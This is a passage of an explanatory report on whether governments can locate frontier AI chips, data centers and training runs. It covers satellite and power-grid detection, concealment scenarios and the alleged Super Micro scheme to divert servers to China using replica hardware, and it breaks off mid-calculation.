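# Can governments know where frontier-scale compute and models actually are?

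## What there is to track, and what knowing its location would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A company builds one in a training run, which means running tens of thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Compute means computing power, and frontier-scale compute is enough chips working together to train a model near the current leading edge. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, citing their possible military uses. Several groups of researchers have also proposed international agreements that would cap the compute anyone may use to train a single model. Enforcing either kind of rule requires some knowledge of where the hardware and the models are.

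### Chips, buildings, runs and files

A government might want to find the chips, the data centers that house them, the training runs that happen there, or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The records on AI chips are best at manufacture and first sale. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. That paper, from the Existential Risk Observatory, reviews ways to enforce an AI treaty and where each one fails. The maker knows how many chips it made and gives each a serial number, and the first sale normally produces an invoice and perhaps a customs entry. After that, the chip is very expensive and small enough to fit in a carton, and no public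 record tracks it from one owner to the next.

A data center stays in one place, and it draws electricity and gives off heat around the clock. How conspicuous it is depends on its size, usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chiller plants, which are unusual on a building that small. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Even a large, steady load does not show that a site is a data center, because cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some with loads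 of up to 500 megawatts.

A training run takes place inside such a building, and the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models. Once a run ends, the evidence of it consists of logs, electricity bills, staff members' memories and the model's weights.

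Model weights are a file that can be copied using very little electricity while leaving the original in place, so a government that finds one copy still doesn't know whether others exist.

### Location, control and use

Asking where compute or a model is can mean asking what its address is, who controls it, or what someone is doing with it. Knowing one of these is often not enough to infer the others.

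A firm's nationality and the location of its equipment can point to different governments. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam the counts are one and four. They write that neither connection alone establishes government control. A government with a building on its territory may have no say over the company that uses it, and the company's home government may have no right to enter the building.

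The owner of a chip may also not be its user. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates. The two companies owned very little of that hardware and rented it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even a fully accurate official list of chip owners could therefore fail to connect two of the world's leading AI developers to the chips they train on. Chips can also change users without moving. For example, SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents out part of its data center capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google.

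A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which has been a problem for export controls. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country gets their computing power without any chip entering China, so a check of the chips' location would have found nothing wrong. When Epoch AI reviewed US rules in April 2026, they generally permitted this, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. A new US rule on such remote access followed in November.

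### Who is looking, and what a declaration leaves out

Within its own borders, a government can compel answers. It can read building permits and utility records, send inspectors, and prosecute people who lie to them. It may not have asked, but the obstacles are legal and administrative, and it has the power to remove them.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the cooperation of the local utility and aerial surveillance needs access to the airspace. A foreign government has no right to either, so in a friendly country it has to negotiate. The United States can, however, attach conditions to the chips before they leave. When it authorized exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).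 The usefulness of such conditions depends on how willing the host is to let somebody check compliance.

Most of that is unavailable against a rival. A government can still use satellites, which need no permission, along with trade statistics and informants, but it cannot tell how much these sources miss. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries' computing clusters, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. A treaty alone would not solve this, because each side would still have to verify that the other was enforcing it at home, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten set aside.

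From any of these positions, much of what a government knows starts as a declaration, which is an owner's or a state's report of what it holds. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a company declares 10,000 chips in one building and has them there, but keeps another 2,000 in a warehouse it did not mention, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

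Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed address and counting, but to test completeness they have to search places that are on no list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the completeness check to be the first part of a treaty to fail as the amount of compute worth worrying about shrinks. They treat monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips from the factory as feasible with known methods. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, though, the regime covers "only the compute that actors choose to show".

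### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

The amount of hardware someone would have to hide depends on the size and duration of the training run. A run's size is measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A developer might, for example, want to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

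Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they reach 40% of the rated speed. Then:

10^26 ÷ (7.78 × 10^6 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 per second × 0.4) ≈ 32,500 H100s

The run would need about 43,000 H100s at 30% utilization and about 26,000 at 50%, so the estimate is no more precise than "about 30,000". The number format affects the count more than utilization does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its H100e on speed with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A developer who did the whole run in 8-bit could complete 10^26 operations with about 16,000 chips. US export rules avoid this dependence on format by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed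 by the length of the numbers in bits.

An H100 is rated to draw 700 watts. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a whole site uses roughly twice the rated draw of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. The run would therefore draw about 45 megawatts, as much as about 36,000 average American homes.

Newer chips lower the figure. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in units of power, and Epoch AI has estimated the H100e behind it. Dividing one by the other gives the power per unit of computing, and hence the power that the 10^26 run would have needed with each year's equipment:

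| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated H100e | Power per H100e | Power for the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW | 63 MW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW | 51 MW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW | 35 MW |

These ratios are rough. OpenAI's power figures are rounded, and Epoch AI derived the chip counts partly from them, so the trend depends on its assumptions about which chips OpenAI had. The direction of the trend is clear, though, and it will continue. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, although it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. The number of physical chips needed is also falling. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so the same run would take about 14,000 of them.

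Analysts can also estimate a site's compute from its power draw, but less reliably than they can estimate power from compute. An analyst who knows only that a site draws 35 megawatts could infer 18,000 H100e using the 2023 ratio or 32,000 using the 2025 one.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised chip exporters to give extra scrutiny to data centers of 10 megawatts or more. At the 2025 ratio, a 10-megawatt site holds about 9,000 H100e and would need more than ten months for the 10^26 run. A 10^24 run, which the strictest of the proposed treaties would prohibit, needs a hundredth as much compute, or about 325 H100e running for 90 days on less than half a megawatt. An electrical load that small is hard to distinguish from those of ordinary commercial customers.

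### The world's stock and its owners

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The 10^26 run would occupy 1/600 of those 20 million.

The stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5 times a year, and if that growth held through 2026, the total would pass 50 million H100e by the end of December. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 very large sites on Epoch AI's July list came to about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, which is probably somewhat high for July because the list includes sites under construction. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100e, enough for sixty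 of the 10^26 runs.

These estimates, drawn from company accounts, analysts and press reports, cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of their uncertainty intervals span about a factor of two. They count chips that have been delivered, which may not be running yet. Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the eventual user, and installation can take weeks or months more. So at any moment, many of the counted chips are in transit or in storage.

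Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Epoch AI added an estimate for smuggled chips weeks later. By country, Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026 that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

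Of 20.2 million H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million to named companies and 1.1 million to China as a group. The remaining 3.4 million, which matter most to anyone worried about hidden capacity, belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners, and they think on the order of a million have no identifiable owner. The size of this remainder is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had been counting some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the "other" category by around a million H100e. That single error in the best public dataset was as large as the whole quantity that might be missing, and thirty times what the 10^26 run needs.

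### US export controls from October 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licenses for exports of certain advanced chips to China. Nvidia and AMD responded with weaker models designed around the limits. At the end of its term the administration went further and adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), among countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. As of February 2026 the rule had not been rescinded, Morgan Lewis reported, so a later government could start enforcing it.

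Policy toward China then loosened in steps. The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20, one of its weaker chips, in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later for a 15% fee. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), a January 2026 BIS rule put this into effect, and BIS now reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of following its earlier policy of denying them.

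The rule's conditions cover more than where the chips are delivered. The rule caps the volume sent to China at half of US sales. Chinese buyers must also establish who their own customers are, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS did not explain how it would verify a Chinese company's answers.

Beijing has since been slow to let the chips in. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in late November awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000. On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about other chips, which had been smuggled into China.

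## Large data centers seen from outside

Most of the chips that these rules cover end up in large buildings, which satellites can photograph in any country. The best-known public list of such buildings is Epoch AI's, which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with just over a dozen sites. A year later it listed 96, ranging from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. Their combined IT power, meaning the electricity that goes to computing equipment and not to cooling or other overheads, was 15.1 gigawatts.

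### From a news story to a chip count

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually find sites for the list through company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. A New York Times report, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of Madison County and found, on a large area of newly cleared land, buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

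An AI data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, except that it has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A building of that size with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's dataset.

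Documents provide some of the information missing from images. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Builders have often installed enough generators to run the whole site, which makes generator capacity a good guide to the site's power, but this is less and less true of the largest sites. Utilities also announce some of the power they have agreed to supply. The utility in Memphis said in May 2025 that it was delivering 150 megawatts to xAI's Colossus data center and would add another 150 that autumn through a new substation.

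If no document gives the power, the researchers estimate it from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat has to match the load. They fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

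The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions (3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton).

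The agreement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a test on fresh sites would be, because the researchers had tuned the model on their reference cases. In theory the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, because the same cooling unit can run at different operating points. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

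The last step goes from power to chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because the developer, Crusoe, has published information on its power and its chips. Six separate sources put the total power of each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. Take their default ratio of 1.4 between a site's total power and its IT power. Each Nvidia B200 chip in this server design is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, and the method multiplies that by 1.74 for the rest of the server and the network. A B200 also does about 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. So, for one building:

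147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips

50,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100e

Eight such buildings come to about 1.02 million H100e, and the dataset lists 1,019,000 for the whole site. Using the lowest and highest of the six power figures instead would have given 48,000 and 65,000 chips per building.

### The chip model is a guess at most sites

Few owners disclose as much as Crusoe did. For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chips from what it thinks the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. The choice matters a great deal, because different chips do very different amounts of work with the same electricity. Dividing IT power by estimated compute shows how much:

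| Site | Owner's chips | IT power | Estimated H100e | Power per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs, several generations | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
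| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

The Omaha row comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and the Chinese one from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which shows what images can establish in a country that publishes little. The researchers followed construction at Horinger from October 2023. Satellites record the colors of an image a moment apart, so a turning fan leaves colored smears. The researchers used these smears to count the first building as running in June 2025, and vapor above its cooling towers in March 2026 suggested that it still was. The next building had cooling towers by then but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so they left it out until May, when its fans were moving and cars were parked outside. They excluded one zone of the campus from the AI count because it lacked the cooling that AI work requires.

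All of this evidence is about the site's power. The chip count also depends on the researchers' belief that the buildings hold Huawei's Ascend processors, and on a reported 76% rack occupancy in the area. On that basis, the site has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest data center by compute. If the same 170 megawatts fed Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Tennessee, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the estimate, and the cooling towers would look the same. A government that suspects a Chinese site of housing smuggled Nvidia hardware therefore can't confirm or rule it out from a photograph.

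### How much of the world the list covers

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the sites in the early dataset held 15% of the world's total compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the share was 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and on December 3 it was 46%. The 90% confidence interval for the 46% figure is 30% to 79%, because both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are estimates.

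Most of the unlisted compute is probably missing because of how the researchers choose sites, not because anyone is hiding it. They work through sites roughly in order of size and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. They say that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant AI compute. Such a site might have a sign on the gate and a page on its operator's website. Someone looking for concealed capacity can't tell from the list whether a missing site is secret or just hasn't been added yet.

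Coverage is thinnest in China, where a rival government would have the most reason to hide sites. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's dataset in September were Chinese, according to Globaïa's visualization of the data, *The Build-out* (2026). China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), written for an Estonian defense think tank. Most were built for ordinary computing, but nobody outside China has published a list of which ones have since filled up with AI chips. The method also has fewer clues to work with there. American counties put building permits online, and American substations stand in the open, while Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings.

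### Asking the owners instead

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year to a European database, with the first reports due in September 2024. At the 2025 ratio of power to compute, 500 kilowatts is only about 450 H100e, far below what satellites can reliably identify.

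The database has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from Epoch AI's. Operators report the site's owner, location, floor area, power and energy use, which are hard for outside analysts to estimate. They don't have to name their tenants or list their AI chips. The directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, and the public sees only aggregated figures. Reporting in the first round was far from complete. The directive leaves penalties to the member states, and an authority needs another source to find operators that didn't report before it can pursue them.

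The Federation of American Scientists found no comprehensive public database of data center locations in the United States or anywhere else, only company directories and compilations from open sources, including an atlas by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The Energy Information Administration has counted cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, but these are a related, separate industry.

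### Construction and heat

Images have been good for catching inaccurate statements by owners. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said its 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against two images. One from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and one from August showed that part of the main building still had no steel. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By August it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

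xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, but photographs from a commissioned flight over the site in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

In both cases, everybody already knew the site's address. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are better for tracking construction than for finding sites, because a building site changes over a wide area for a year or more, while a finished data center hardly changes. It doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic.

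After construction ends, heat can show whether a data center is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building with a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. Satellites can now also detect this heat, though in less detail. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which operates thermal satellites, released an image with a resolution of 3.5 meters showing activity at a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. That site belongs to a bitcoin miner, and an AI data center with the same load would give off the same heat, so heat shows that the machines are on but not which kind of data center it is.

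### Could a frontier site stay hidden?

Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that large data centers can be found because it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. This is convincing for the largest sites. Epoch AI calculated in June that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record holders now draw around a gigawatt.

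A secret project wouldn't have to match the record, though. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 35 to 45 megawatts, depending on the equipment. Whether a frontier site can be hidden therefore depends on whether "frontier" means the biggest in the world or big enough for a run of that size.

The main published test at the smaller sizes is an automatic classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The common statement that satellites can find anything above 10 megawatts is based on this thin evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their own threshold rests on this single analysis.

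A classifier that recognizes every real data center it is tested on may also flag many other buildings by mistake. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging even one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false alarms there alone. The Federation of American Scientists still considers automatic detection "primarily conceptual", because it would need a large number of training images and data centers are hard to tell from other industrial sites.

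Clymer's result applies to sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can fully rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their only upper limit on a hidden cluster is the roughly one million chips without a known owner. The 10^26 run, at about 30,000 H100s, is well within the range they can't rule out.

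### Underground, underwater or inside a factory

Building a data center underground hides most of what analysts look for in satellite images. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that methods for detecting underground construction exist but may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from any other tunnel or bunker. The facility would still need power. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on that scale, so a state with such reactors might power a site without the public grid. They also give some weight to spies, leaks and whistleblowers, which can reveal a site at any depth.

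*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100e could be hidden on the seabed. The idea is plausible, since Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney for two years and a Chinese company, Highlander, operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Cooling would be manageable, and so would power, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required.

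The hard part of running a large cluster on the seabed is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many faults require somebody to unplug a network part and plug it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

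Teague and colleagues found that a working underwater data center capsule would be hard to detect, because its heat would rarely show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Building and installing it would be much harder to hide. Making the hulls takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Most of that work happens in known shipyards or aboard vessels that broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues judge an underwater site less likely than one that is underground or disguised as an industrial facility.

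A data center hidden inside an industrial plant needs a plant that already uses a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many such plants the United States has. Its example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP by operating continuously for two years. The cluster would draw 32 megawatts and need at least 5,000 square meters for chips and cooling. The paper assumes that the plant must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, because a smaller plant's electricity use would jump suspiciously. About fifty American industrial sites are large enough, all in well-documented industries such as refining, steel and semiconductors. Inspectors could visit all of them in a year. The weak point of the estimate is the factor of five, which is a judgment about what a utility would notice.

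### What electricity records can find

Electricity grid data is more useful than overhead imagery for finding smaller clusters. Parshall examined how small a cluster a government could find with American grid data, starting with 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, they draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. Many commercial customers use that much power, so Parshall also considered how the load varies over the day. A typical business closes at night, so its average load is about half its peak, while AI chips run around the clock and their average stays close to the peak.

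Few buildings draw power as steadily as large data centers do, though cold stores and telephone exchanges also have flat loads. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. In ComStock, a model meant to represent the national building stock, the rate was about 7.5 in 492,000. Of the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would have to visit about 7,000 at the metered rate or 14 at the ComStock rate. The real number could be anywhere between, because the metered sample is not representative and a model of typical buildings probably undercounts unusual ones.

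Utilities have already done something similar. Sacramento's utility used to send police lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, located the theft by comparing the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as his smallest cluster. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

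That is good evidence that a determined utility can find many small hidden loads, including ones that bypass the meter. The search worked because the growers were taking power from BC Hydro's own network and BC Hydro wanted to stop them. A cluster behind the meter of a large, paying host leaves no such discrepancy, and Parshall expects that inspectors would have to search for those in person. In many of his scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year. Dividing a cluster among many small sites makes each one easier to disguise, but the owner needs many cooperative hosts, and inspectors need to find only one to expose the network. Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid. His method also assumes that a government is searching its own territory for private evaders, whereas a state hiding its own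 cluster would control the meters.

### Who is inside, and doing what

A government may find a data center, measure its power and estimate its chips, and still not know who uses it. In 2025 xAI had a cluster in an Atlanta data center it shares with other tenants. The cooling equipment serves all of them, so it could not be used to estimate how many chips xAI had. Epoch AI's record, as reproduced by Globaïa, lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s for xAI. Those figures come from documents submitted to a local development authority, which Business Insider reported.

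What a data center is computing is harder still to observe. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modeling or financial computing. He found no published study measuring how often detection based on power data would raise false alarms. A meter at the facility can reveal more, because power draw follows a different pattern when a model is being trained than when it is answering users' questions, but someone needs access to the meter. Even an inspector inside the building might not be shown everything. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking that AI data centers have no hidden rooms where undeclared chips could run.

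## The Super Micro case: what inspectors were shown

Inspectors can count every server at a site and still get a false total. In August 2025 the compliance team of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, recorded 2,107 servers at a customer in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. US prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China.

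Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 2,107 of them would hold about 17,000. That would be about half the number needed for the 10^26 run if the chips were H100s, and more than enough if they were Nvidia's newer B200s.

### What the indictment alleges

The indictment, unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on March 19, 2026, charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to the manufacturer and its customer only as "the U.S. Manufacturer" and "Company-1", but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. Everything in the indictment is an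 allegation unless a defendant admits it or a court finds it proved.

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives of Company-1, which is based in Southeast Asia, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody had the license required to export them to China.

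AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, but the Justice Department uses that figure for everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. In its release, the department specifically says that at least $510 million worth reached China, all of it within a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. It also refers to "massive quantities" overall, so prosecutors clearly believe the total was higher. Sales records are enough to establish the $2.5 billion, but establishing how much reached China requires evidence of where the servers went.

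### How each check went wrong

Before shipping, Super Micro had to establish who would use the servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records naming Company-1 as the user. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the compliance team still put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data center space for its purchases.

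Rybicki, an outside commentator on the case for Fortune (2026), called the scheme "one apparently that was not detected by the compliance function". If the indictment is right, that is a little unfair to the staff, who noticed something odd about the customer but worked for a company in which a co-founder wanted the sales to go through.

The August 2025 audit should have been a stronger check because it involved visiting the warehouses. But Chang had allegedly worked with Company-1 to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replicas for inspection where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers. The count may well have been accurate, but it could not establish that the objects counted were servers.

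In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection, called a post-shipment verification, to confirm that exported goods were at the locations listed in the paperwork. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for the inspection and attached serial-number labels to them. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to the Commerce officer. The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived.

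Even a perfect inspection that December could only have discovered the loss and prevented more, because the servers that prosecutors say left in the spring had been gone for seven months.

### One guilty plea and one denial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among those prosecutors announced in March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12 and says it requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for September 2027.

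The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts but does not prove the case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the three men deceived the company too. Super Micro ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers its trade compliance program.

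### What would have been harder to fake

The alleged deception worked on what the inspectors looked at, which was documents, boxes, labels and outward appearance. A replica can match a real server in all of these, but it cannot compute. In principle, an inspector could choose some servers, have them switched on, and read each chip's identity from the chip itself instead of from a sticker.

The number of servers to test is small if the inspector chooses them at random. Suppose a share *f* of the servers are replicas and the inspector tests *n* of them. The chance of picking only genuine ones is about:

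(1 − *f*)^*n*

If every server is a replica, testing one is enough. If one in ten is a replica, 29 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if one in a hundred is, it takes about 300 tests. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a host who knows the choice in advance needs only a few real ones.

An owner could also show the same working servers at two warehouses. Comparing the chips' identities with the manufacturer's sales records would address this, but confirming that the servers stayed after the inspector left would take repeated visits or some continuous check.

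Switching on servers has practical difficulties. Each needs several kilowatts and proper cooling, which a storage warehouse may not have, and a visiting officer generally depends on the owner's cooperation. An easier check is to ask someone outside the transaction. By the rule of thumb that a site uses twice the rated draw of its chips, 2,107 servers with eight H100s each would use about 24 megawatts when running:

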